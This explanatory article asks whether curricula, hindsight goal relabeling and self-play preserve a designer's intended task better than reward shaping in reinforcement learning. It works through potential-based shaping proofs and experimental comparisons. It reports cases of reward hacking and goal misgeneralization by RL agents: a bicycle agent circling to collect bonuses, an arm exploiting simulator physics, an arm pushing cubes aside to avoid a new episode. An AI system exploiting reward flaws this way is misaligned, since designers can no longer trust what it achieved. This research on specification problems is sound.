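# Whether curricula, goal relabeling and self-play preserve a designer's task better than reward shaping

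## What does it mean for training to be faithful to a designer's intent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The designer writes a rule that assigns numerical rewards, rather than showing the program what to do, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Programs trained this way have played Atari games, beaten the best human players at Go and flown helicopters.

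Training can take very long when the program is rewarded only at the moment of success, and designers have two broad ways to speed it up. One is reward shaping, or adding extra rewards for progress. The other keeps the reward unchanged and changes what the program practises on. A designer can begin with easy tasks and move on to harder ones (a curriculum), store a failed attempt as if the outcome it reached had been its goal (goal relabeling), or train the program against or alongside copies of itself (self-play; used loosely, the term also covers a second learner that sets tasks for the first). This second approach is appealing partly because it seems to keep the task exactly as the designer wrote it, though whether it does depends on what counts as the task.

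### A robot arm and a shelf

A designer wants a robot arm to move a block from a table to a shelf. The agent is the program that controls the arm. At each time step, it receives the state, here the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the position of the block, and picks an action, here a small movement of the gripper or its fingers. The environment, which is everything outside the agent (the motors, the block, gravity), then moves to a new state, and the reward function produces a number. Here the number is 1 on the step when the block comes to rest on the shelf and 0 on every other step. One attempt is called an episode, and it ends with success or when time runs out.

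The rule by which the agent chooses actions is its policy. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward on the opening step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.98, a block that reaches the shelf at step 50 gives a return of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. At step 100 the return is about 0.13. So the arm does better by being quick, although the reward function contains nothing about speed. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return, "expected" because block positions and the outcomes of movements involve chance.

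A sparse reward is one that comes only when the task is done. Its main advantage is that it is easy to write, since a line or two of code can check whether a block is on a shelf. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this kind of reward with an earlier cost function for stacking one brick on another, whose designers had to carefully weight five fairly complicated terms. Writing such a function takes expertise in both the algorithm and the task. It also takes some idea of what good behaviour will look like, which the designer may not have.

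A sparse reward is hard to learn from. An untrained arm moves more or less at random, and to earn the reward of 1 it has to reach the block, close its fingers, lift, carry the block over the shelf and let go. If, for illustration, random movement completed each of these five stages one time in twenty, one episode in 3.2 million would succeed. All the others would have a return of 0, so the algorithm could not distinguish a near miss from an episode in which the arm never reached the block.

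Andrychowicz and colleagues isolate the difficulty in a toy puzzle. The state is a row of bits, each action flips one of them, and the agent receives −1 on every step until the row matches a target pattern. A row of 40 bits has more than a trillion possible patterns, and they argue that beyond that length a standard algorithm will never receive any reward but −1. In their test, a standard deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates the return to expect from each action) solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits. They also argue that methods that push an agent to visit more varied states do not help here, because there are too many states to explore.

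Each of the four remedies would change something different about the arm.

Shaping would add small rewards for progress, say 0.01 for each centimetre the gripper moves closer to the block or the block moves closer to the shelf. The arm would then receive some reward on almost every useful step, but it would be rewarded for more than getting the block onto the shelf.

A curriculum would start the early episodes with the block already in the gripper, a few centimetres from the shelf, and move the starting point farther away as the arm's success rate rose. The reward would stay at 1 for a block on the shelf and 0 otherwise.

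Relabeling requires a policy that takes a target position as an extra input, so the shelf is one of many possible targets. When the arm drops the block on the left corner of the table, the algorithm stores the attempt a second time as a success at moving the block there.

Self-play would add a second agent that chooses where the block starts each episode and earns its own reward, for instance when the arm fails. The arm's reward would stay the same, but the positions it practised on would depend on what the second agent had learned.

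### Three things that can match the intention, or miss it

Designers start with an intention, which usually has no precise mathematical form. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls conveying to a machine learning system what its designers want "specification", and notes that the nuances of many tasks are hard to state precisely. Someone who wants a block on a shelf probably also wants the block unbroken and the other things on the shelf left standing, even in rooms that were never simulated. "Faithful to the designer's intent" can then describe the written reward, the trained objective or the learned goal.

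The written reward, meaning the reward function as the designer wrote it down, is faithful if it ranks outcomes the way the designer would. Even a simple, sparse reward can leave out something that matters. For example, "1 when the block is on the shelf" gives the same reward whether the arm sets the block down gently or hurls it there.

The trained objective is the quantity that the algorithm actually pushes up. It includes the written reward, but also the mix of situations over which the algorithm averages that reward. Let c stand for one concrete task: a starting position for the block, a target, a layout of the room, perhaps the behaviour of another agent. Let V(π; c) be the expected return of policy π on task c, and let p be the probability distribution from which training draws its tasks. Then the trained objective is

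J(π; p) = E[V(π; c)], with c drawn from p,

or, when the tasks are few enough to list, the sum over all tasks of p(c) · V(π; c). Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define expected return in this form for whole collections of tasks. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use it too, and define the reward function separately from the distribution over levels (a level is one concrete setting of an adjustable environment, such as one maze layout).

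Changing p can change which policy training favours, even if the reward stays the same. Suppose that hollow and solid blocks look identical, and the arm must choose a grip before it can feel the weight. A fast grip always succeeds with hollow blocks but succeeds with only 20% of solid ones. A slow grip succeeds with 80% of either. Without discounting, the return is just the chance of success. If 90% of the training blocks are hollow, the fast grip scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 and the slow one 0.80, so training should favour the fast grip. If half of the blocks are hollow, the fast grip scores 0.60 and the slow one still scores 0.80. The slow grip is better whenever fewer than three quarters of the blocks are hollow.

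So p is a designer's choice, just as the reward is. The designer decides where the simulated blocks may lie and how often each kind turns up, accepts the simulator's defaults, or lets an algorithm decide. Kirk and colleagues give the example of Procgen, a suite of video games with automatically generated levels, where the usual protocol trains an agent on 200 fixed levels and then tests it on the full range. Their framework also includes a version of the problem in which the learning algorithm may adjust p during training, as an adaptive curriculum does. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) separates the choice of reward from the choice of p. It keeps the reward function fixed and varies physical properties such as gravity and friction, with one distribution of these properties for training and another for evaluation. The evaluation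 distribution stands in for the deployment distribution, the mix of situations that the agent will meet in use.

In these terms, shaping changes the reward inside V, and a curriculum changes p. Self-play also changes p if the other agent is treated as part of the task, which Kirk and colleagues accept is mathematically equivalent to treating it as a separate player. Relabeling is harder to classify. In the set-up that Andrychowicz and colleagues use, each episode begins by drawing a starting state and a goal, and every goal has its own reward function. The goals are therefore part of c, and relabeling changes how often each goal appears in the stored experience from which the agent learns. But the distinction between changing the reward and changing the distribution is less clear here, because choosing which goals an agent practises also determines how much weight each reward function gets.

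Designers also change p for reasons that have little to do with their final goal. One of the tasks in *Hindsight Experience Replay* was to pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not at first train any policy to do it, so they recorded a single state in which the gripper already held the box and started half of the training episodes from there. They later found that they could do without this if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air. In both cases they kept the success test but changed the situations over which the algorithm averaged it, because training would not work otherwise.

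The learned goal is the goal that the trained agent appears to pursue in situations it did not encounter in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts behaviour as consistent with a goal in some setting if it can be viewed as performing that task well there. The program need not represent the goal or desire it. Several goals can fit the same behaviour. If a robot arm is trained to put a block on a shelf, and the shelf is on the left in every training episode, its behaviour fits both "put the block on the shelf" and "put the block down on the left". Pursuing either goal earns full reward, so distinguishing them requires a room with the shelf on the right. If the arm still carries the block smoothly to the empty left side, it shows goal misgeneralization, which is competent pursuit of an unintended goal even though the training reward was correct.

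Training can depart from the designer's intent in three ways. The reward can be wrong. The reward can be right, but p can give the wrong weight to some of the situations that matter. Or the reward and p can both be reasonable, but the learned policy can still behave in new situations as though it had learned another task.

### The claim and the counterclaim

The argument for leaving the reward alone is that people are better at recognising success than at deciding how much to reward progress. A designer can usually say what counts as the block being on the shelf. It is much harder to say how much a centimetre of progress should count relative to a firm grip or a smooth path, and each extra term is another chance to reward the wrong thing. Potential-based shaping, which restricts the form of the bonus, is an attempt to avoid this problem. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics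 Randomization* (2017) uses a binary reward partly because a shaped one can be difficult to design for complex tasks and may bias the policy towards worse behaviour. Andrychowicz and colleagues write that shaped rewards would often be "a compromise on the metric we truly care about", such as plain success or failure. If the added terms cause the problem, a method that adds none should preserve the designer's intent. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes a similar claim for relabeling, saying that it makes useful signals far more frequent while "preserving the semantic meaning of the original task structure".

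The counterclaim is that these methods only move the error from the reward to p. An algorithm maximises J(π; p), which depends on p as well as on the written reward, so a method that changes p changes J just as an extra reward term would. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a self-driving car in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Ice on the road is rare and hard to see in advance, but a curriculum that seeks out difficult conditions will include a lot of it. The resulting policy may drive as if ice were common, going very slowly even in fair weather. Although the reward function has not changed, training has optimised the policy for a different utility function from the one that describes the real roads.

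Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend this idea beyond curricula. They assume the reward signal is reliable even in unusual situations, and see the danger in how rarely training includes situations that distinguish the intended goal from a similar one. On this view, a designer who starts half of all episodes with the block already in the gripper changes the objective, even if the reward for putting the block on the shelf stays the same, because the arm is now trained for a world in which it starts with the block half the time.

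## What does reward shaping do to a task, and can the damage be avoided?

Shaping adds a bonus to the written reward, and the algorithm maximises the sum. The best-known account of how this goes wrong is Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Their agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. To help it reach the goal, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their diagnosis: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". The agent earned the bonus on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and was not penalised on the other half.

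### What a loop is worth

A simpler setting shows how large the effect can be. An agent moves along a corridor one step at a time and earns a reward of 1 on reaching the far end, where the episode stops. The designer adds 0.1 for each step closer and nothing for a step back, and γ is 0.99. If the agent steps forward and back for ever, it earns 0.1 on every other step:

0.1 + 0.1γ² + 0.1γ⁴ + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03

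Reaching the end is worth at most 1, plus any bonuses the agent earns on the way. From ten steps away, walking straight there gives about 0.91 for the goal and 0.96 in bonuses, or 1.87 in total. Even one step from the end, finishing is worth 1.1, while turning back and then looping is worth 4.97, so the best policy under the shaped reward never finishes. Just 12 rounds of the loop, or 24 steps, earn more than the 1 that the designer assigned to reaching the goal.

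In this corridor, the loop stops being worthwhile once the bonus falls to about 0.02 per step. Raising the discount factor γ to 0.999 lowers that threshold to about 0.002, so a bonus that was safe before could make the loop worthwhile again.

*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) reproduced the bicycle problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner, and the task rewarded it only for reaching the bottom right. The researchers added a seemingly sensible bonus of 1 for every move right or down and ran 50 training runs of 100 episodes each. The agent learned to go round in a cycle to keep collecting the bonus, so its performance got worse as training went on. More training could not fix this, because the algorithm was getting better at maximising an objective whose best policy was wrong for the task.

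### Bonuses that cancel out

The bicycle agent gained credit for approaching the goal and kept it when it rode away. The remedy is to take the credit back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form of a bonus that does this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any function of the state. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

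F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor as in the return. Their theorem is that every policy that is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it, and the other way round.

The reason is visible when the bonuses of one episode are written out. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

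The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so does every later term. This is a telescoping sum. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the term is zero as long as the final state has zero potential. Either way, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions don't affect its starting state, so the shaped return is the original return minus a number that is the same for every policy.

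This result is stronger than the theorem's wording suggests, because it covers bad policies as well as optimal ones. A policy that fell 0.05 short of the best return before shaping falls exactly 0.05 short afterwards, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, as Klassen points out. The result also holds for any training distribution p, because shaping lowers the trained objective J(π; p) by the average of Φ(s₀) over the starting states in p, which does not depend on π.

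In the corridor, suppose the agent starts ten steps from the end, and the potential is 0.1 for each step covered but 0 at the end itself. The agent earns 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099 for its first step forward. If it then steps back, it earns 0.99 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, which is worth −0.099 after one step of discounting. The round trip therefore earns nothing, however often the agent repeats it. If the agent walks to the end instead, it collects bonuses worth about 0.82 over the first nine steps and loses the same amount on the tenth, when the potential falls from 0.9 to 0. It is left with 0.91 for reaching the goal, the same as without shaping, so it does better by finishing than by looping.

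The bonus always adds up to zero, but it changes when the agent receives feedback, so that some now arrives at the moment the agent makes progress.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. A designer can always multiply the rewards by a positive constant, but any other change that is not potential-based may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer can assume something more about the environment. The argument is easiest to follow without discounting. If a bonus adds up to the same total along every route between any two states, one can define Φ for each state as the total collected on the way there from a fixed starting state, so the bonus is potential-based. A bonus that is not potential-based must therefore favour one route over another between the same two states. One can then construct a task in which the favoured route earns slightly less of the original reward than the other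 route, but more once the bonus is added.

So a bonus must meet this condition to be safe in every environment, though one that violates it can still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, adding 0.01 for each step closer to the end of the corridor is not potential-based, but at γ = 0.99 the best policy is still to walk straight there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. To use the changes that are safe only in particular environments, a designer has to know how the environment responds to actions, and reinforcement learning is often attractive because the designer doesn't know this.

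### A bonus as a first guess

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one. A good potential is close to the optimal value function, which gives the highest expected return from each state. If Φ equaled that function exactly, the reward plus bonus would average zero for the best action in any state and less than zero for every worse action. The agent could then choose well by looking one step ahead.

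Nobody knows the exact function before training, but a rough estimate can be easy to write. In one of the grid tasks that Klassen describes from the 1999 paper, each step gives a reward of -1, and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. A move towards the goal therefore gains about 0.8 of a step on average, so a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another task, the agent must collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depends on how many it has collected.

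The idea that a potential is an estimate turns out to be literally true for some algorithms. In 2003, Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that use Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table of Q-values, where Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, the algorithm adjusts Q(s, a) by a fraction of the error

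r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. One learner starts from some initial table and receives the potential-based bonus on every step. The other receives no bonus, but its initial table has Φ(s) added to every entry for state s.

Given the same experiences, both learners make the same adjustments. For the learner without a bonus, the estimate for the next state adds an extra γΦ(s′) to the error, and the estimate for the current state subtracts an extra Φ(s). The sum, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is the bonus that the other learner receives. The tables therefore still differ by Φ(s) after the first adjustment, so the next adjustments are also equal, and the same holds throughout training.

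The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities. Their tables differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a given state, and the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' values. Wiewiora shows this for the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest value, and for two common rules that add randomness so that the agent explores.

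This gives another way to see why the bonus does not change the task. The bonus has the same effect as a set of starting estimates, which experience then corrects. A poor potential therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can make that policy impractically slow to learn. In tasks where the agent has to reach a goal as fast as possible, the time needed to find the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting estimates are too low. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially.

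### Where the guarantee runs out

When an episode ends, the telescoping sum leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which designers can easily overlook. This term has to be zero, or at least the same for all policies. Suppose there is no discounting and the robot arm's potential rises from 0 at the table to 1 on the shelf. Placing the block on the shelf works 40% of the time, and otherwise the block falls to the floor, where the potential is 0. Dropping the block into a tray beside the shelf always works, but it ends the episode with no reward at a potential of 0.9. Under the written reward, trying for the shelf is worth 0.4 and using the tray is worth 0. If the final states keep their potentials, trying for the shelf is worth 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.8 and using the tray is worth 0.9, so training should favour the tray. Setting the potential to 0 in every state that ends an episode restores the values to 0.4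 and 0. A time limit can cause the same problem if the training code treats it as the end of the episode and keeps the last potential.

Another difficulty is that people's advice is often about actions and may not fit into a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states. If she assigns that action a potential of 1 in both, and it leads from one state to the other, the bonus is 1 − 1 = 0 and her advice is lost. They wanted to let designers state such advice directly, as an ordinary reward, and have an algorithm translate it into potentials.

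Harutyunyan and colleagues' method learns the potential during training, so the potential keeps changing. This need not break the guarantee, because Devlin and Kudenko had shown in 2012 that the sum still telescopes if the agent loses the same amount of potential on leaving a state as it gained on entering it. Harutyunyan and colleagues applied this result to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state, and claimed that the optimal policy would not change if all potentials started at zero. On the 20-by-20 grid, their agent received the same advice that had trapped the directly shaped agent, and learned considerably faster than an agent with no advice.

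*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed in theory and by experiment that the claim was wrong. When an agent compares two actions midway through training, the relevant sum of shaping rewards starts at that moment, so it leaves the current potential of the chosen action rather than the initial zero. That potential differs between actions, so it can change which action looks better. The original experiments had used good advice, which speeds up learning even if the guarantee fails, and had not tested whether bad advice could change the final policy. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restores the guarantee, but found that good advice no longer sped up learning once the correction was applied.

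They proposed a simpler method, which leaves the reward alone and biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice, with the bias fading to zero over time. In their experiments, agents trained this way learned faster when the advice was useful and still reached the optimal policy when it was misleading. The episode is a warning about proofs in this area, because the flawed guarantee went uncorrected for five years and the method built on it had performed well in its published tests.

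Even a correct guarantee covers only how policies rank, and a training run may stop long before it reaches the best one. The individual bonuses can also mislead an agent during training. In a long corridor where the potential rises by 0.1 with each step forward, the first step earns a bonus of 0.099, and each later step earns 0.001 less than the one before. After a hundred steps, the bonus for moving forward is negative. The bonuses still cancel in total, so walking on is still the best policy, but an agent that has not yet found the goal now receives small penalties for progress.

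### A humanoid that learns to run

Experiments are needed to show how much this matters with a neural network and a complicated body. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds. Their baseline reward had two terms for matching the commanded forward and turning speeds, plus penalties for things like jerky movement, high torque and falling. They added three shaping terms that are common in robotics, which encouraged an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. They trained ten policies with the baseline reward only, ten with the shaping terms added directly, and ten with the same terms turned into potentials. To make the comparison fair, they scored all the policies on the baseline reward.

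Potential-based shaping gave only a marginal gain in speed and a slightly higher final return. Its clearer advantage was consistency, as the variance between the ten runs was 0.946 at the end of training, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline reward alone.

Jeon and colleagues picked a target body height by hand as a guide. Policies trained with the direct bonus ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while those trained with the potential-based version ran at 0.639 metres. The direct bonus made the target height part of what the robot was trained to achieve, whereas potential-based shaping let the robot settle at another height if that served the baseline reward better.

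They then varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth of its normal value to ten times that value. The potential-based policies changed little. When the shaping terms were added directly with large weights, the policies maximised them at the expense of the baseline reward. The bonus for an upright torso did the most harm, because a running body leans into turns and sways. The practical benefit of the theorem is that designers don't need to get the size of the bonuses exactly right if the bonuses cancel.

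The experiment did not quite meet the conditions of the theorem, though. Discounting the potentials made training unstable, so Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in the bonus while keeping it at 0.99 in the rest of the algorithm. They acknowledge that this technically gives up policy invariance. A little algebra shows by how much:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is proper potential-based shaping. The remainder is a direct bonus at one hundredth of the potential's weight, which distorts the task slightly. The robot was still free to ignore the height target, which suggests that the bonus had little effect here, but the distortion would grow with the size of the potentials.

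The humanoid also shows that training can settle on a policy that isn't optimal. Policies trained on the baseline reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues think the inward stance helped the robot stay up early in training and then persisted. Both kinds of shaping removed it. The potential-based terms barely changed the objective, but they led training to a different solution that was better under the same baseline reward. This was a case study of one robot, so the exact figures may not carry over to others.

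Changing the reward therefore doesn't always change the task. The bonus that sent the bicycle round in circles and a potential-based bonus both alter the reward on almost every step, but only the first alters which policy is best. This weakens the argument that designers should avoid shaping because any added term compromises the original goal. The argument still matters in practice because, according to Jeon and colleagues, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping, which doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Potential-based shaping does, but only for the reward as written. If that reward ignores whether the arm hurls the block onto the shelf, the best policy with potential-based shaping may still hurl it.

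## Why leave the reward alone, and what do side-by-side tests show?

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but many researchers would still rather add no extra rewards, mainly because they doubt that designers know enough to choose good ones.

### The case for a plain success test

Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) write in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* that shaping often requires information that is hard to get outside a simulator, such as the exact positions of objects, or knowledge of the steps by which the agent should complete the task. To reward the robot arm for every centimetre of progress, the training code must track the block throughout the episode, whereas a success test could use just a sensor on the shelf. The bonus also assumes that closer is better, which is false when the arm has to reach around an obstacle.

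In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) adopt the principle from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook that the reward should specify what the designer wants and leave the method open. They also cite Booth and colleagues (2023), who showed that tuning a reward by trial and error can fit it too closely to one learning algorithm. A reward that only tests whether the block is on the shelf doesn't have this problem.

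In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a target, with a reward of 0 when the puck was close enough and −1 otherwise. They varied 95 parameters of the simulation during training, and the policy then worked on a real arm with no further training. A binary reward can therefore be enough, though they didn't train a policy with a shaped reward for comparison. Three of the four authors had also worked on hindsight experience replay (HER), the standard form of goal relabeling, so this paper and the HER paper are not independent support for the argument.

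The weakness of a success test is that any method that works will pass it. In the pushing task in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, the agent learned to press the box into the simulated table so that the contact forces pushed it out onto the target. Andrychowicz and colleagues stopped this by adding a penalty for objects that penetrate each other. Even this well-known demonstration of learning from binary rewards needed an extra reward term, though the term corrected the task rather than rewarding progress.

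A success test can also contain arbitrary choices. In the same experiments, a pushed box only 5 centimetres wide could end up to 7 centimetres from its target and still count as a success. For sliding a puck, the limit was 20 centimetres.

### Replacing success with distance

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on three simulated tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and picking up a box and holding it in the air. With binary rewards, a standard algorithm called DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) solved none of them. With HER added, it solved all three almost perfectly. They then replaced the binary reward with

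r = λ|g − s|ᵖ − |g − s′|ᵖ

where g is the target position, and s and s′ are the object's positions before and after the action. If λ is 0, the agent pays a penalty at every step for the distance that remains. If λ is 1, it earns a reward for the progress made in that step. Neither DDPG alone nor DDPG with HER solved any of the tasks with any of these rewards. Rescaling the distances didn't help, and neither did an extra term that drew the gripper towards the object.

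Andrychowicz and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the algorithm was optimising distance, while success depended only on whether the object was near the target at the end. The other is that the distance reward penalised clumsy attempts. An agent that cannot yet control a box will often knock it the wrong way, so it does better by leaving the box alone, and some of their agents learned to do this.

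This is strong evidence against these particular rewards, but it doesn't test potential-based shaping. With λ at 1, the reward looks like a potential-based bonus whose potential is minus the distance, except that the discount factor is missing. If it had been included, the bonuses would have added up to the same total for every policy, leaving the agent nothing to optimise because the researchers had removed the success reward. Without it, and with future rewards discounted at 0.98, the same algebra as for the humanoid leaves a penalty of 0.02 times the remaining distance. Both of the researchers' versions therefore reward keeping the object close to the target throughout, differing only in how strongly. A fair test of potential-based shaping would have added the bonus to the binary reward.

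More recent results also suggest that removing the success reward is risky. *TimeRewarder* (2025) presents a method that learns a dense reward from videos of a task. A dense reward gives feedback on most steps. In one experiment, the researchers removed the environment's sparse reward and trained agents only on the learned one. The agents made progress on part of the task but never completed it, although the training run was very short, at 200,000 frames.

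But replacing the reward can also work. In *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025), a baseline algorithm did badly on two tasks in which a simulated arm reaches for a target. Training it on minus the distance to the target, instead of the sparse reward, made the gap between it and the paper's own method 3.6 times smaller, with performance still measured in the original environments. Reaching is probably the best case for a distance reward because moving the hand closer is nearly always right, whereas an arm pushing a box may first have to go around behind it.

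### Sparse rewards do best with relabeling

Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm and a simulated robot hand. They trained DDPG with and without HER, on sparse and dense rewards, running each of the four combinations five times.

OpenAI's 2018 release post, *Ingredients for robotics research*, compares DDPG with and without HER, using sparse and dense rewards, on a task in which the hand turns a block to a target orientation. HER with sparse rewards did much better than the other combinations. HER with dense rewards learned, but less well, and DDPG alone mostly failed with either reward. OpenAI found the same general pattern in most of the environments. When the two rewards gave different results without HER, though, dense rewards were usually easier to learn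 from.

So the better reward depended on the algorithm, probably because relabeling already solves the problem dense rewards are meant to solve. With HER, at least half of the replayed attempts contain some reward other than −1. The agent then has less to gain from distance information, but the distance reward can still lead it to the wrong behaviour. An agent without HER lacks these successes, so even a somewhat misleading reward may be better than none.

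The comparison therefore supports sparse rewards combined with relabeling, rather than sparse rewards alone. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that simple distance rewards can trap an agent in local optima, but that methods based on HER still need a lot of experience in complex environments.

### Changing the world instead of the reward

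Co-Reyes and colleagues compared reward shaping with what they call environment shaping, which makes the training world easier at first. Their agents had to learn in one long episode, with no resets. In a hunting task, an agent had to pick up an axe and then catch a deer. Environment shaping added deer that walked towards the agent. Once the agent had caught these, only the deer that ran away were left. In a factory task, the agent had to collect wood and metal from other workers and make an axe. Environment shaping made the workers more likely to approach the agent.

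All the agents received a reward of 100 for completing the task. One group also received a distance reward, which subtracted 0.01 times the distance to the next thing the agent needed and added 1 for picking up a resource. Another received "one-time shaping", which added 1 for picking up a resource and subtracted 100 for dropping it. Co-Reyes and colleagues then tested every agent on 100 environments from the original task, without any help, and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

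Environment shaping gave better final performance on all the tasks, most clearly on hunting and factory. The failures of the other agents match the rewards they received. In one hunting example, the agent trained with the distance reward walked to the axe and then to the deer, but didn't interact with either. The agent with one-time shaping picked up the axe and then stood still. The environment-shaped agents finished the task within 15 steps. In a harder world with walls, the distance reward caused agents to get stuck in corners.

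Environment shaping also requires knowledge of the task. Someone had to realise that docile deer and helpful workers would make the early steps easier. In the factory task, an agent acting at random took an average of 908 steps to earn its first reward in the ordinary world and 407 in the shaped one.

Co-Reyes and colleagues also estimate how much this could help in theory. Suppose a task has k parts, each part takes H correct moves, and the agent chooses at random among A actions. The difficulty of finding the reward grows roughly as A to the power kH. If the environment lets the agent learn one part at a time, the difficulty grows as k times A to the power H. With four actions and three parts of five moves each, this reduces the figure from about a billion to about 3,000. Their result assumes that the environment changes gradually and that training ends in its original version, so the agent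 can't stay in the helpful one.

The experiment therefore compares two ways of using a designer's knowledge. It shows that plausible bonuses can do worse than plausible changes to the environment. But neither shaped reward was potential-based, and better bonuses might have closed the gap.

It also doesn't show what goal the agents had learned. The 100 test environments came from the original task, which is the right way to test whether a trained policy does well on the task as the designer wrote it. But an agent that had learned to chase anything that moves could catch deer just as well as one that had learned to hunt deer. Telling them apart would require a world with other moving things in it. The tests of robot arms have the same limitation, as do many newer tests. For example, *DISCOVER* (2025), which keeps a sparse reward and automatically chooses practice goals, evaluates its agents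 only on the designer's target goal.

In practice, designers often change the reward and the tasks together. Anca, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning*, trained a simulated arm to stack three cubes. With all the reward terms active from the start, the arm never learned the task. A staggered reward, which made the arm place the cubes in sequence, gave 81% success. A curriculum that required one more cube at each stage reached 90%, but only when the researchers also varied the stacking order. With a fixed order, it scored 0%.

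A variant of their curriculum that allowed more time at each stage produced a new exploit. The arm placed the first cube correctly and then pushed it aside with the second, because finishing would have started a new episode with negative rewards. When the researchers set the bonus for finishing too high, the arm threw the cubes towards their targets instead of building a tower. The shaped reward and the schedule had together produced the pushing exploit.

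### Slower learning and better final policies

The usual argument for dense rewards is speed. Vasan and colleagues tested this with a simulated two-jointed arm that had to move its fingertip to a target. They compared three rewards, with 30 runs each:

- A guiding reward penalised the distance to the target and paid 1 per step inside it.
- A contact reward paid 1 per step inside the target and 0 elsewhere.
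- A minimum-time reward charged 1 per step until the fingertip reached the target and almost stopped, which ended the episode.

Policies learned fastest with the guiding reward and slowest with the minimum-time reward. But the final minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and about twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed inside the target for longer. On the hard version, they also scored higher on the guiding reward than the policies trained on it, which were evidently far from the best possible under that reward. So the problem with the guiding reward wasn't only that it specified the wrong behaviour.

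The three set-ups differed in more than shaping, so shaping may not be why some final policies were worse. Episodes with the guiding and contact rewards always lasted 1,000 steps, while minimum-time episodes ended on success. Only the minimum-time task required the arm to slow down, which probably helped it stay on the target. The contact reward only signals success and has no shaping, yet its policies also did worse than the minimum-time ones. How an episode ends may therefore matter as much as whether the reward is dense.

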